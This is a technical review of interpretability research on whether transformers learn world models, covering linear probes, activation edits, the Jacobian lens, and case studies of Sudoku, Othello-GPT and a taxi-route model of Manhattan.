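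Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains that the match isn't enough because such matches are everywhere. Seven books on a shelf correspond to the days of the week, with "to the left of" in place of "before", but the shelf isn't a calendar unless somebody uses it as one. In a rat's brain, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to be active together. According to several models of route planning, the rat uses this pattern to find the shortest way to a goal. If so, the rat's success depends on how well the pattern matches its surroundings, which satisfies the second condition.

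The first condition adds a requirement to the definition by Li and colleagues, which a list of separate facts would satisfy. For example, a network could represent which street corner a taxi is on without representing which corners are connected. The second condition resembles the causal one above.

Williams also points out that in a model trained only on text, an internal structure might match the world only because it matches the text, which in turn matches the world. If "violet" and "purple" appear in similar sentences, a model that captures how people use the words will place them close together, whether or not it represents colours. Testing whether the structure represents the world or only the text would require cases where the two lead to different answers.

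### The search, step by step

The researcher first guesses which variables make up the state, then labels many inputs with the true values of those variables. The researcher has to choose contrasting examples carefully, because a probe trained to separate texts about politicians from texts about rocks may detect people, or politics, instead of politicians.

The next step is to train a probe at every layer and test it on new inputs. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe estimates

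$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the bias $b$. Suppose a probe for the lamp is 97% accurate at layer 6. That figure means little without comparisons:

- The same kind of probe on the raw input shows whether the state was already there to read. For the lamp, it should score about 50%.
- A probe on an untrained network shows how much comes from the architecture, since even random layers mix their inputs in nonlinear ways.
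- A probe trained on shuffled labels should be no better than chance on new inputs. If it is, the test set probably overlaps with the training set.

Probes on a trained model should be compared with a baseline. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* mentions that even probes on random projections of Othello moves reproduced some of the board's layout, though more weakly than probes on a trained model.

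If the probe passes, the researcher needs a direction to edit. One option is the probe's own weight vector $w$. Another is the difference of means, the average activation when the property holds minus the average when it doesn't:

$$d = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{x \in D_+} x \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{x \in D_-} x$$

The best probe direction and the difference of means can differ a lot. Suppose the network writes the lamp's state $s$ (1 for on, −1 for off) into the first of two numbers, and some unrelated quantity $n$ is added to both, so that $x = (s+n,\ n)$. The best probe is $w = (1, -1)$, because subtracting the second number removes $n$ and leaves $s$. But the difference of means is $d = (2, 0)$, which is the direction the network uses for the lamp. Editing along $w$ would also change the second number. However, if $n$ tends to be higher when the lamp is on, $d$ will include some of $n$ too.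 Beckmann and colleagues found that, in a transformer trained on routes through Manhattan, difference-of-means directions identified the current intersection better than probes did.

Finally, the researcher moves the activation along the direction until it matches the other state and lets the rest of the network run. The output must change to fit the new state. After three presses, switching the represented lamp off should turn "bright" into "dark". If the output is "wait" instead, the edit has only damaged the network. An edit of the same size in a random direction should leave "bright" in place. A failed edit doesn't rule out a world model, because several layers of a transformer may read and write the same state, and changing it at one layer may not be enough.

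### A Sudoku model without cells

In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) searched for a world model in a transformer that solves Sudoku, where every row, column and 3 × 3 box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. They trained the eight-layer transformer on written-out solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. Most tokens place one digit in one cell, and special tokens mark the end of the clues and the start or failure of a guess. On 150,000 new puzzles, the model got 98.4% of cells and 97.5% of whole grids right.

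The obvious variables to probe for are the contents of the 81 cells. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained a probe for each cell at the token that ends the clues, and accuracy never rose above about 80%. From this result alone, one would conclude that the model represents the board only approximately.

Probes for two other kinds of variable were right every time. In layers 4 to 6, probes identified which digits are still possible in each cell. In the middle layers, 243 probes identified whether a given digit is present in a given row, column or box.

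The geometry suggests that the second set of variables is more basic. For a fixed digit, the probe directions of two cells had a cosine similarity of about 0.33 if the cells shared exactly one of row, column and box, about 0.65 if they shared two, and about 0 if they shared none. These values are close to the 1/3, 2/3 and 0 expected if each cell's direction were the sum of three perpendicular directions of equal length, one each for its row, column and box.

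Knowing which digits are in each row, column and box doesn't determine what is in a cell. A 5 in the top left corner puts a 5 in row 1, column 1 and the first box, but so do three 5s at row 1, column 7; row 6, column 1; and row 2, column 2. The difference doesn't matter for deciding where a 5 may go next. The model's variables represent the digits in each row, column and box, which are what the puzzle's rules constrain. The first set of probes looked instead for the digit in each cell, which is how people draw the puzzle. Similarly, linear probes for Othello worked only after researchers replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours".

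At the end of the clues, though, these facts fail the "learned" condition. Whether a row contains a 5 is a linear function of the input, because it depends only on whether one of nine possible clue tokens has appeared. The clues also give the contents of the cells, so the result shows which facts the model gathers at that position, but not that it had to compute them. Limited space may partly explain the selection, since a stream of 576 dimensions has room for 243 facts to have perpendicular directions, but not for all 729 possible placements.

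The state is harder to work out from the input later in a solution, because a failed guess cancels earlier placements. Kniazev and Fijalkow applied the same probes at later positions. The fixed thresholds became outdated as the grid filled up, but the probes for the middle layers still ranked present digits above absent ones almost perfectly (AUROC about 1.0). The most informative results would be those for only the puzzles with failed guesses. Comparisons with an untrained network and shuffled labels would also be useful.

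To test whether the model uses these directions, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 boards on which it was about to place a digit $d$ in some cell. They edited the activation $x$ as if $d$ were already in that cell's row, column and box, taking the values from the activation $x_{\text{next}}$ one step later:

$$x' = x + \sum_{S}\left(\hat{w}_{S,d}\cdot x_{\text{next}} - \hat{w}_{S,d}\cdot x\right)\hat{w}_{S,d}$$

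Here $S$ runs over the row, the column and the box, and $\hat{w}_{S,d}$ is the probe direction scaled to length 1. In the middle of the network, the edit lowered the placement's logit from 16.8 to about −8 and changed the model's first choice on more than 99% of the boards. About three quarters of the new choices were legal on the original board, so the model usually switched to a sensible alternative. But the edit also lowered the logit by 9 to 15 in the first three layers, where the researchers say the representation hasn't formed yet. Some of the effect may be general disruption, which edits in random directions would help measure.

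They also found that many attention heads in the middle layers apply the rules locally. These heads concentrate on particular rows, columns or boxes, or on groups of three. They lower the logits of digits already present there and raise those of absent ones. Replacing the output of one such head with its average raised the logits of illegal placements in its own region by 0.9 to 1.7, and slightly lowered them in a comparable region elsewhere.

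The last MLP block contains 91 neurons that detect when a cell has only one possible digit left. Every cell has at least one such neuron, and ten cells have two. When active, the neuron promotes all nine digits for its cell almost equally. This is enough because the correct digit already leads the other eight in 98.8% of cases, so the neuron only has to raise its cell's digits above those for other cells.

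On 1,000 boards with two such cells, the researchers ablated the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill. The correct placement's logit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit for the placement in the other cell rose by 0.7. These neurons are heuristics in the forum post's sense, and they read from a world model.

### When nobody has a list of variables

Sudoku's rules let the researchers work out a second set of variables when the first one failed. Ordinary text provides no such set of variables, so early work on language models started with properties that people can look up, such as where places are and when events happened.

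In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-2 and Pythia models and recovered the locations of landmarks and the dates of events. Along some directions in the activations, events were in chronological order. Many people took this as evidence that language models contain maps and timelines.

Later work made the finding look less conclusive. Li and colleagues point out that counts of which words appear near each other already contain a rough linear model of geography. Lyon and Marseille share many neighbours in text, so a table of counts would place them close together without any neural network. More work is needed to show that the models learned their maps in the strict sense. Williams adds that a model might not use a readable map when it answers. A direct test would move a city to new coordinates inside the model and check whether the model's answers about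 distances and neighbouring towns change to match.

Belief-state geometry avoids guessing the variables by deriving them from the process that generates the data. Suppose a process has hidden states, and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that it emits token $x$ and moves from state $i$ to state $j$. An ideal predictor can't see the state, so it keeps a probability $b_i$ for each one and updates these after every token:

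$$b'_j = \frac{\sum_i b_i\, T^{(x)}_{ij}}{\sum_{i,k} b_i\, T^{(x)}_{ik}}$$

Suppose a process emits "sun" with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B, and then stays in its state with probability 0.9. If each state starts at 50%, seeing one "sun" raises the probability that the process is now in A to $(0.36 + 0.015)/0.55$, or about 68%. With three hidden states, every set of state probabilities is a point in a triangle, and for some processes the points that can occur form a fractal.

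In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on processes of this kind and recovered the fractal with a linear map from the residual stream. Although the models were trained to predict the next token, the representation also included distinctions that affect only the tokens after it. However, a linear fit doesn't show that the network uses the geometry. The method also requires knowing the process that generated the data, and nobody can write down the hidden states behind ordinary text.

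### The Jacobian lens

Another approach takes its candidates from the model's own vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to output, immediately or later in the text.

The logit lens reads every layer as if it used the same directions as the last one. If a middle layer writes "spider" along $(1, 0)$ and later layers turn this into $(0, 1)$ before the unembedding, the logit lens will misread it. The J-lens corrects for such changes with a matrix for each layer $\ell$:

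$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The derivative measures how a small change in the stream at position $t$ affects the last layer at the same or a later position $t'$. Averaging over all such pairs in 1,000 texts removes most of what is specific to one context. Including later positions helps because a model often stores a fact before using it. After "Michael Jordan", for example, "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but likely to appear later.

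Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the model answered 6.

Gurnee and colleagues tested 50 questions with an unstated middle step. When they swapped the concept in that step for another, Sonnet 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the new concept in 70% of trials, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in 54%. Swaps of the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has the answer. This makes it less likely that the swaps worked only because the "spider" direction, for example, already contained some of the answer "8".

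The lens can also show properties that the model isn't using. On Spanish passages, "Spanish" appeared in the readout for every task the researchers tried. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when they asked which language the passage was in. It also changed the model's example of an author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Whether a representation passes the causal test can therefore depend on the task.

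The lens can also miss information that the model seems to use. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them at about the right place, but a character count appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked the model for it. The lens could therefore miss a world model entirely if the transformer uses it only for routine prediction. Combinations of a few lens directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

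*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, found the evidence for a shared store of intermediate concepts strong but described the lens as an approximation to that store. The lens has one direction per token, so it will miss concepts that take several tokens. The reviewer also expects false positives. One reader tested the lens as a detector of models that silently follow hints. It detected nothing on the control inputs, but didn't beat a word-count baseline by the margin set in advance.

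The J-lens may also need a large model or enough data. *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that it did worse than the plain logit lens, but used at most 150 sequences to fit it.

Two revisions try to reduce the noise. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes how the derivatives pass back through the network, so that fewer errors build up. On a question about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, but the J-lens did not until layer 14. Larger models gained more from the change, and the smallest gained nothing.

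The J++ lens includes this change. It also sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each cluster and combines the matrices with learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The result is still one matrix per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), who describe the work as preliminary in *Circuits Updates*, report that this lens reveals intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier version.

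These tests check whether a lens finds a concept that the researchers already expected, such as Japan. They can't measure how often it misses a variable that nobody thought of, which was the problem with the first Sudoku probes. A ranked list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate. If a text describes a red box and a blue ball, a readout of "red", "blue", "box" and "ball" doesn't show which object is red. The lens can suggest variables for a search, but researchers need further probes and edits to find out whether the model connects them as they are connected in the world.

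## Can a world model be built out of heuristics?

In the Sudoku model, simple neurons read from a world model. That leaves open whether a transformer fills in its world model using one general procedure or many local rules. Researchers have studied this most closely in the board game Othello, where one move can change the colour of distant discs.

### The board in the activations

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. When neither player can move, whoever has more discs wins.

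Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each of its 60 tokens stands for a square where a player can place a disc, and the training data contained nothing else about the board or the rules. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers chose one of the four possible first moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

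They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, not much better than linear probes trained on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer cut the error to 1.7%, but a probe that powerful might be computing part of the board state itself.

The interventions are better evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one disc changed. Using the legal moves on the changed board, they then counted the illegal moves among the model's top predictions and the legal moves missing from them. The model averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

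Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work after all, with accuracy of up to 99.6%, if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. These labels suit the task because the rules for legal moves are the same for both colours. The edits also became simpler. Adding one probe direction to the residual stream at every layer was enough to change a disc's colour, and cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

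The board can therefore be read from the model's activations and affects its predictions, but it doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the model often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it gets the whole board right. This held even when Nanda and colleagues checked only the squares that make the moves legal. They suspect that simpler circuits take over, since late in the game there are few empty squares and most of them are legal moves. Editing the board still changed the predictions in late positions, so the model seems to use both the board and the simpler circuits.

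### One rule on one position

In 2024, student researchers in a training programme run by Nanda tried to find out how Othello-GPT computes the state of the board. Their best guess was that it combines many independent rules, each about a small part of the board.

Empty squares are easy to identify. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, one of the project's notes, reports that the embedding records which square a player has just used, and attention heads in the first layer pass this information to later positions. Working out who owns the other squares is harder, because discs keep changing colour.

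A second note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces one case. (Letters label rows from the top, digits label columns starting from 0, and layers are also numbered from 0.) The sixth move of a game was A4. After layer 0, a probe gave C4 about equal chances of being "mine" and "theirs", but after layer 1 it clearly favoured the correct answer, "theirs".

Because the stream is a sum, this change can be split among the components. The attention heads in layer 1 contributed 0.19 in the direction "C4 is mine", and the MLP block contributed −0.77. Neuron 421 alone accounted for about 37% of the change. About 60% of that neuron's activation came from signals that A4 had just been played, so this path accounts for $0.37 \times 0.60$, or about 22%, of the change.

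If a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, neuron 421 pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". It doesn't need to check D4, which is one of the four central squares and is never empty. The model checks B4 with a layer 0 neuron that suppresses neuron 421 unless B4 was played earlier in the game. The check on C4 was not traced.

Here is part of an invented position in which Black is about to play A4:

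| | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | empty | empty | Black plays here |
| **B** | empty | white | white |
| **C** | black | white | white |
| **D** | empty | black | black |
| **E** | empty | white | white |
| **F** | empty | empty | empty |

The new disc traps B4 and C4 against D4, so both turn black. White moves next, and from White's perspective B4, C4 and D4 are "theirs", as the rule predicts.

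Now suppose D4 is white. The column below A4 is then white down to the empty square F4, so Black traps nothing there. A4 is still legal because it traps B3 against C2 on the diagonal. B4, C4 and D4 stay white, which makes them "mine" for White. But the neuron is still active because B4 and C4 are occupied, and it wrongly pushes all three squares away from "mine".

In 13 of the 50 games checked, B4 and C4 were not both "theirs" after A4. In six of these, one of the two squares was empty, and the neuron was correctly inactive. In the other seven, at least one was "mine", and the neuron was wrongly active. The probes still showed the right owner by layer 4 in all seven, so other components must have outweighed the neuron's error.

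The students also reported that the rule doesn't carry over to other parts of the board. Someone who understands why A4 captures discs in column 4 also understands why A3 captures them in column 3, but the model needs different neurons for the two cases. The architecture may explain this. An MLP block applies the same weights at every position in the sequence of moves, but the squares of the board are different directions within a single residual stream, so what the network learns about one column doesn't automatically transfer to another.

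This is a convincing account of one neuron, but it rests on tracing contributions rather than ablation. The author leaves it to future work to show that the model computes the rest of the board in the same way.

### How many neurons follow rules?

The evidence is broader for the model's second step, computing the legal moves from the board. A move is legal if a straight line of the opponent's discs runs from the empty square to one of the player's own. An 8 × 8 board has 1,036 possible patterns of this kind. For about 75% of them, the students found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that detects the pattern almost without error, sometimes along with other patterns that allow the same move.

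Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for rule-based neurons. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move, to predict the neuron's activation. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. When they replaced such neurons with the outputs of their trees, the model still predicted legal moves well. Removing the neurons instead made its predictions much worse, especially in layers 5 and 6.

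They also tested individual rules by ablating, for each square, the neurons that respond to one pattern that makes the square legal. They then compared positions with that pattern to positions where another pattern made the square legal. Outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with the ablated pattern and 0.76% of positions with another pattern. The neurons are therefore fairly specific to their patterns. But the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of positions with the ablated pattern, so the model must have other ways to recognise that the move is legal.

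These rules mostly describe how the model uses the board state. Singh and colleagues found fewer rule-like neurons in layers 0 to 4, where the model computes that state, and they describe the representations in those layers as distributed.

*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) found a similar gap using transcoders on a six-layer transformer for Othello on a 6 × 6 board. The decision trees could use 700 properties of the game. For 58.1% of the features in layer 0, the trees predicted almost perfectly when the feature was active. This share fell to 10.4% in layer 2, 4.1% in layer 4 and 1.8% in layer 5. Many of the well-predicted features in layer 0 only record facts about the input, such as whether a certain square has come up yet.

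The standard was strict. A rule had to have an F1 score above 0.99, which combines how many activations the rule catches with how often it is right. With a threshold of 0.90, 58% of the features in layer 4 pass. But most of the unexplained features in that layer seem to compute which discs change colour and in which directions, the step that the A4 neuron takes part in. Zhang suspects that the list of 700 properties lacks the right concepts. That may be so, but until someone adds the missing concepts, we can't tell whether these features follow rules of another kind or no simple rules.

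### A general copying mechanism

In his bachelor's thesis, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) tried to explain how the network builds the whole board. He found that much of this happens in attention. Most heads attend either to the current player's earlier moves or to the opponent's, and copy each disc's colour from those positions. Recent moves and moves that changed the disc's colour count for more.

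In one example, the model's board after layer 0 still had D3 as white two moves after Black had captured it. At the next move, attention in layer 1 averaged over the earlier positions, gave most weight to the capture and correctly made D3 black. A simplified version of this mechanism matched the real attention output on 82% of occupied squares, and on up to 97% for some combinations of layer, move and square. Copying colours is much more general than the A4 rule, although different heads cover different parts of the board.

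The MLP blocks then have to compute which discs the new move captures. Maar found a neuron that did this along one diagonal, and expected to find neurons for every other case. He defined each rule by the disc at the far end of the line, the direction and the number of captured discs, and assigned neurons to each rule by their average activation. Then he replaced the other neurons' activations with their averages. If the rules were right, the model should still have changed the correct discs. But it did no better than when he replaced every neuron's activation with its average, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched a rule that he left many of them intact.

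Maar calls this mild evidence against the view that individual neurons implement interpretable rules. He adds that he tested only one narrow kind of rule and that his code may have had a bug.

The result is stronger evidence against a bag of exact heuristics than against a bag of rough ones. Maar's rules are exact, because they require a line of the right colours with the right disc at the end. The A4 neuron doesn't check colours, so it doesn't follow such a rule, and other neurons correct its mistakes. If most of the computation works like that, keeping only the neurons that match an exact rule would remove many of the rough rules and the corrections. The result therefore doesn't rule out the students' hypothesis, but allowing rough rules makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Supporting it would require writing down the rough rules and showing that they reproduce the board.

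### Shouldn't a compact algorithm win?

A short program can compute the state of an Othello board exactly. For each move, it places the new disc, looks along eight directions and flips the trapped discs. A network that learned this program would need fewer separate parts and make no mistakes. Small networks trained on modular addition found a compact method, so we might reasonably expect a network trained on Othello to do the same.

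But the program works one move at a time. If $b_t$ is the board after move $m_t$ and $U$ is the updating rule, then

$$b_t = U(b_{t-1}, m_t)$$

and a full game needs 60 updates in a row. A transformer can't feed its finished answer back into an earlier layer. Suppose it completes the board for move 29 in layer 5. At move 30, only layers 6 and 7 can read that result, which is too late to use it in layer 5. If every exact update takes one layer, eight layers can follow a chain of only eight moves. Nanda and colleagues point out that this kind of recursion would take as many layers as the longest game has moves.

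The model therefore has to work out each board from unfinished versions of earlier boards. Rules that are usually right help because they give later layers something to correct. Maar also found that within each layer, the model's board is very accurate up to a certain point in the game and then becomes less accurate, as one would expect if longer games need more layers.

Several commenters on the students' report concluded that a bag of heuristics may be close to the best a network of this shape can do. One tried to think of a more algorithmic solution to program into the weights and came up with little, but had not thought about it very hard.

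The fixed-depth argument rules out the step-by-step program but not every compact method, because some long histories have a shortcut. For example, a network can compute whether a lamp is on from just the total number of times its switch was pressed, and attention can add up information from all positions at once. Othello may have no such shortcut, since a move's effect depends on the disc colours at that moment, but none of the commenters proved this.

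Depth also matters much less for the second job, because the model can check all the patterns at the same time once it has computed the board. Even a program with one short rule for legal moves has to apply it to every square and direction, and on parallel hardware this would look like many separate local checks, as another commenter noted. The pattern neurons are therefore weak evidence against a compact algorithm, because one template could describe them all. The A4 neuron is better evidence because it departs from the template that an exact program would use.

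Size may matter as well as depth. Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters, enough to store many special cases, and the students wondered if a smaller model would have to learn something more compact. Training narrower and deeper networks on the same games would help separate the two explanations. If rules like the A4 neuron's became exact as layers were added, limited depth would be the more likely reason that some of Othello-GPT's rules are rough.

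### Is it still a world model?

A model can have a real board representation and still compute it piecemeal. The interventions show that later layers use the board, but not how earlier layers produced it. A collection of rough rules can produce an accurate board if their errors cancel or later layers correct them.

The model also seems to have a single representation of the board. Singh and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the residual stream after layer 5 and trained a new linear probe. Its accuracy was 33%, no better than guessing, compared with 99.4% before the removal. Many rules therefore appear to write to and read from the same representation, which would make it a useful summary of their combined effect.

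Local rules may also explain why the edits worked on boards that no game can reach. A neuron that checks three squares in a line works the same way whatever is on the rest of the board. A model that had memorised whole boards would have no stored board to match these.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the Othello work to seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to about 3 to 6%. Yuan and Søgaard could also map one model's activations closely onto another's with a linear transformation, which they take as stronger evidence for a world model than probe results.

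I is doubtful that it is stronger.

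## Can a model with a faithful map still behave as if it had none?

Othello-GPT almost always predicts legal moves, as one would expect if it has an accurate internal board. Researchers have disagreed more about a transformer trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. In 2024, one team concluded from the model's routes that it had no coherent map of the streets, but in September 2026 another team examined the same network's internals and found one.

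### Good directions, bad map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) uses a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of moves, each in one of eight compass directions, such as "N NW E", followed by an end token. The sequence doesn't name the intersections along the way, so a model has to work out where each move leads.

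The researchers trained three models, one on shortest paths between real pick-up and drop-off points, one on shortest paths with simulated traffic, and one on random walks. All three did well on the usual tests. At least 96% of their routes for new trips were valid, over 99% of their top predictions were legal turns, and a linear probe identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

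Making legal moves is a weak test of whether a model tracks the state of a game. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the grid will nearly always make a legal move, because a move is illegal only when the column is already full. Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at longer continuations.

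Their compression test compares two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Any continuation the model accepts after one route, it should also accept after the other. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after the first route and failed the pair if any move in any continuation had a probability of 1% or less after the second. The distinction test compares routes that lead to different situations and measures whether the model accepts a continuation only where it is legal.

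In the detour test, the researchers replaced some of the model's moves with other legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination within 100 moves.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% random detours | 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 0% |
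| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 74% |

The random-walk model's score at 75% detours fell to 51% when the researchers forced the model to take its lowest-ranked legal move instead of a random one.

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. An algorithm followed each generated route, for 6,400 random trips, along the real streets for as long as it could. At an illegal turn, it added whichever new street let the route continue longest. The random-walk model's map was full of streets that passed over other streets or ran in impossible directions. As a control, the researchers relabelled random moves in valid routes to match the model's error rate. These routes produced a map much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model didn't just have the right map and make occasional mistakes.

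### How the result reached the public

MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) quoted Vafa saying that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (September 2025) used the Manhattan result to argue that today's generative AI appears to learn "bags of heuristics" instead of world models. Live Science presented the same result as a finding about large language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

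These accounts are imprecise about some details that matter here. The detour test overrode 1% of the model's moves without closing any streets. The sharp drop at 1% occurred in the two shortest-path models, while the random-walk model, whose tangled map illustrated the paper, was unaffected. The taxi models had learned only directions. Vafa and colleagues tested GPT-4 only on logic puzzles about seating plans. It solved every puzzle that had a single answer but scored 0.21 for compression.

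### The map inside

Beckmann and colleagues studied the random-walk model, which they call TaxiGPT. It has 48 layers and a 1,600-dimensional residual stream. They computed a difference-of-means direction for each intersection. At layer 18, these directions identified the taxi's position on new rides with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections.

To test whether the model uses this position, the researchers chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the destination but needed different moves to reach it. With the taxi at the first intersection, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the stream and added the second's. The model then chose the correct move for the second intersection in 93% of cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when they used the directions of random intersections.

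A map also has to include the streets. The researchers injected one intersection's direction into an averaged prompt, gave the model a move, and checked which of the 4,516 directions grew most. The correct next intersection's direction grew most for 76.6% of streets and was in the top five for 93.3%. The researchers also trained linear probes to predict where each possible move would lead. The probes were right 89.2% of the time on intersections left out of training, compared with 0.03% for shuffled targets.

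Beckmann and colleagues call the map "highly faithful". That seems fair for the intersections but a little generous for the streets, since both tests miss some streets. Part of the shortfall may come from the injection test itself. In a smaller model, the injection test's top-five score fell from 59% to 32% late in training, while the probes' accuracy rose from 72% to 83%.

TaxiGPT keeps a running estimate of its position instead of retracing the whole route at every move. When the researchers erased the position information at all earlier moves in rides of 27 to 34 moves, their accuracy in reading the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping it for only the most recent earlier move raised accuracy to 60%, and keeping it for the last six raised it to 92%. Erasing information about the moves themselves barely changed this accuracy. Othello-GPT's attention heads similarly copy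 disc colours from earlier positions.

This map could still consist of heuristics. To update its position, the model needs facts such as "north from this intersection leads to that one", and for an irregular street plan, a long table of such facts may be close to the shortest possible description. A corner-by-corner patchwork is a consistent map if its entries agree with each other, although Quanta contrasts the two. Beckmann and colleagues identified directions in the residual stream but not the individual neurons that update them, so their work doesn't show how piecemeal the updating is.

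### The goal compass

Knowing which turns are legal isn't enough to reach a destination. Beckmann and colleagues found that TaxiGPT also represents the direction of the goal, in what they call a goal compass. They sorted activations into 16 groups by the bearing $\theta_b$ from the taxi to its destination, after subtracting each intersection's average. From the group averages $\mu_b$, they then computed two directions:

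$$p = \sum_b \mu_b \cos\theta_b, \qquad q = \sum_b \mu_b \sin\theta_b$$

The activation's angle in a particular plane gives the bearing, with a median error of 18.1 degrees at layer 16. When the researchers set this angle, the model travelled in the chosen direction over the next 12 moves, also with a median error of 18.1 degrees.

With the compass removed, more than 99% of the model's moves were still legal, but it reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away on only 23% of rides, down from 94%. Removing a random plane had no such effect. The intersection's direction therefore mainly determines which turns are legal, and the compass helps select among them.

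### From a weak signal to an illegal turn

The 4,516 intersection directions are in superposition, with 90% of their variance in 244 dimensions. On average, a direction is just 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour. The model can therefore confuse two intersections when the signal for the true one is weak.

Here is a made-up example with three intersections. The taxi is at A, whose direction is $(1, 0)$. B has the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the same legal moves as A, north and east. C has the direction $(0, 1)$, and only south and west are legal there. The stream contains a signal of strength $s$ along A's direction plus interference of $(0, 3)$, so it equals $(s, 3)$. Its dot products with the three directions are:

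| Signal $s$ | A | B | C | Strongest | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 3.0 | A | Legal |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 3.0 | B | Legal, because A and B allow the same moves |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | C | Illegal |

If B allowed only south and west, even the mild error in the second row would cause an illegal turn. Placing intersections with the same legal moves close together avoids this, an arrangement Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves. For 91% of intersections, the intersection's direction was closer to its own group's average than to any other group's. A mild error therefore usually leads to a legal move, and the record of recent positions can then correct the estimate.

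The signal weakens when the destination is far away or the route so far is unlikely, and interference grows with the number of moves taken. The trips used to reconstruct the map, which Beckmann and colleagues call the stress test, combine these conditions. Their median distance from start to destination was 32 moves, compared with 9 in ordinary rides. States with at least 60 moves taken and 20 remaining made up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of the stress test, but accounted for 57% of the stress test's illegal turns.

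Overall, 8.5% of the stress-test rides included an illegal turn. The researchers sorted these turns into types and measured how much of the probability of illegal moves disappeared when they removed the interference:

| Type | Share | What happens | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full corruption | 29% | The signal is so weak that an unrelated intersection is strongest | 63% |
| Fatal slip | 25% | An overlapping intersection with different legal moves is strongest | 80% |
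| Silent slip | 24% | The true intersection is strongest, but others still promote an illegal move | 90% |
| Give-up slip | 16% | A feature that promotes stopping is active, and interference is high | 74% |

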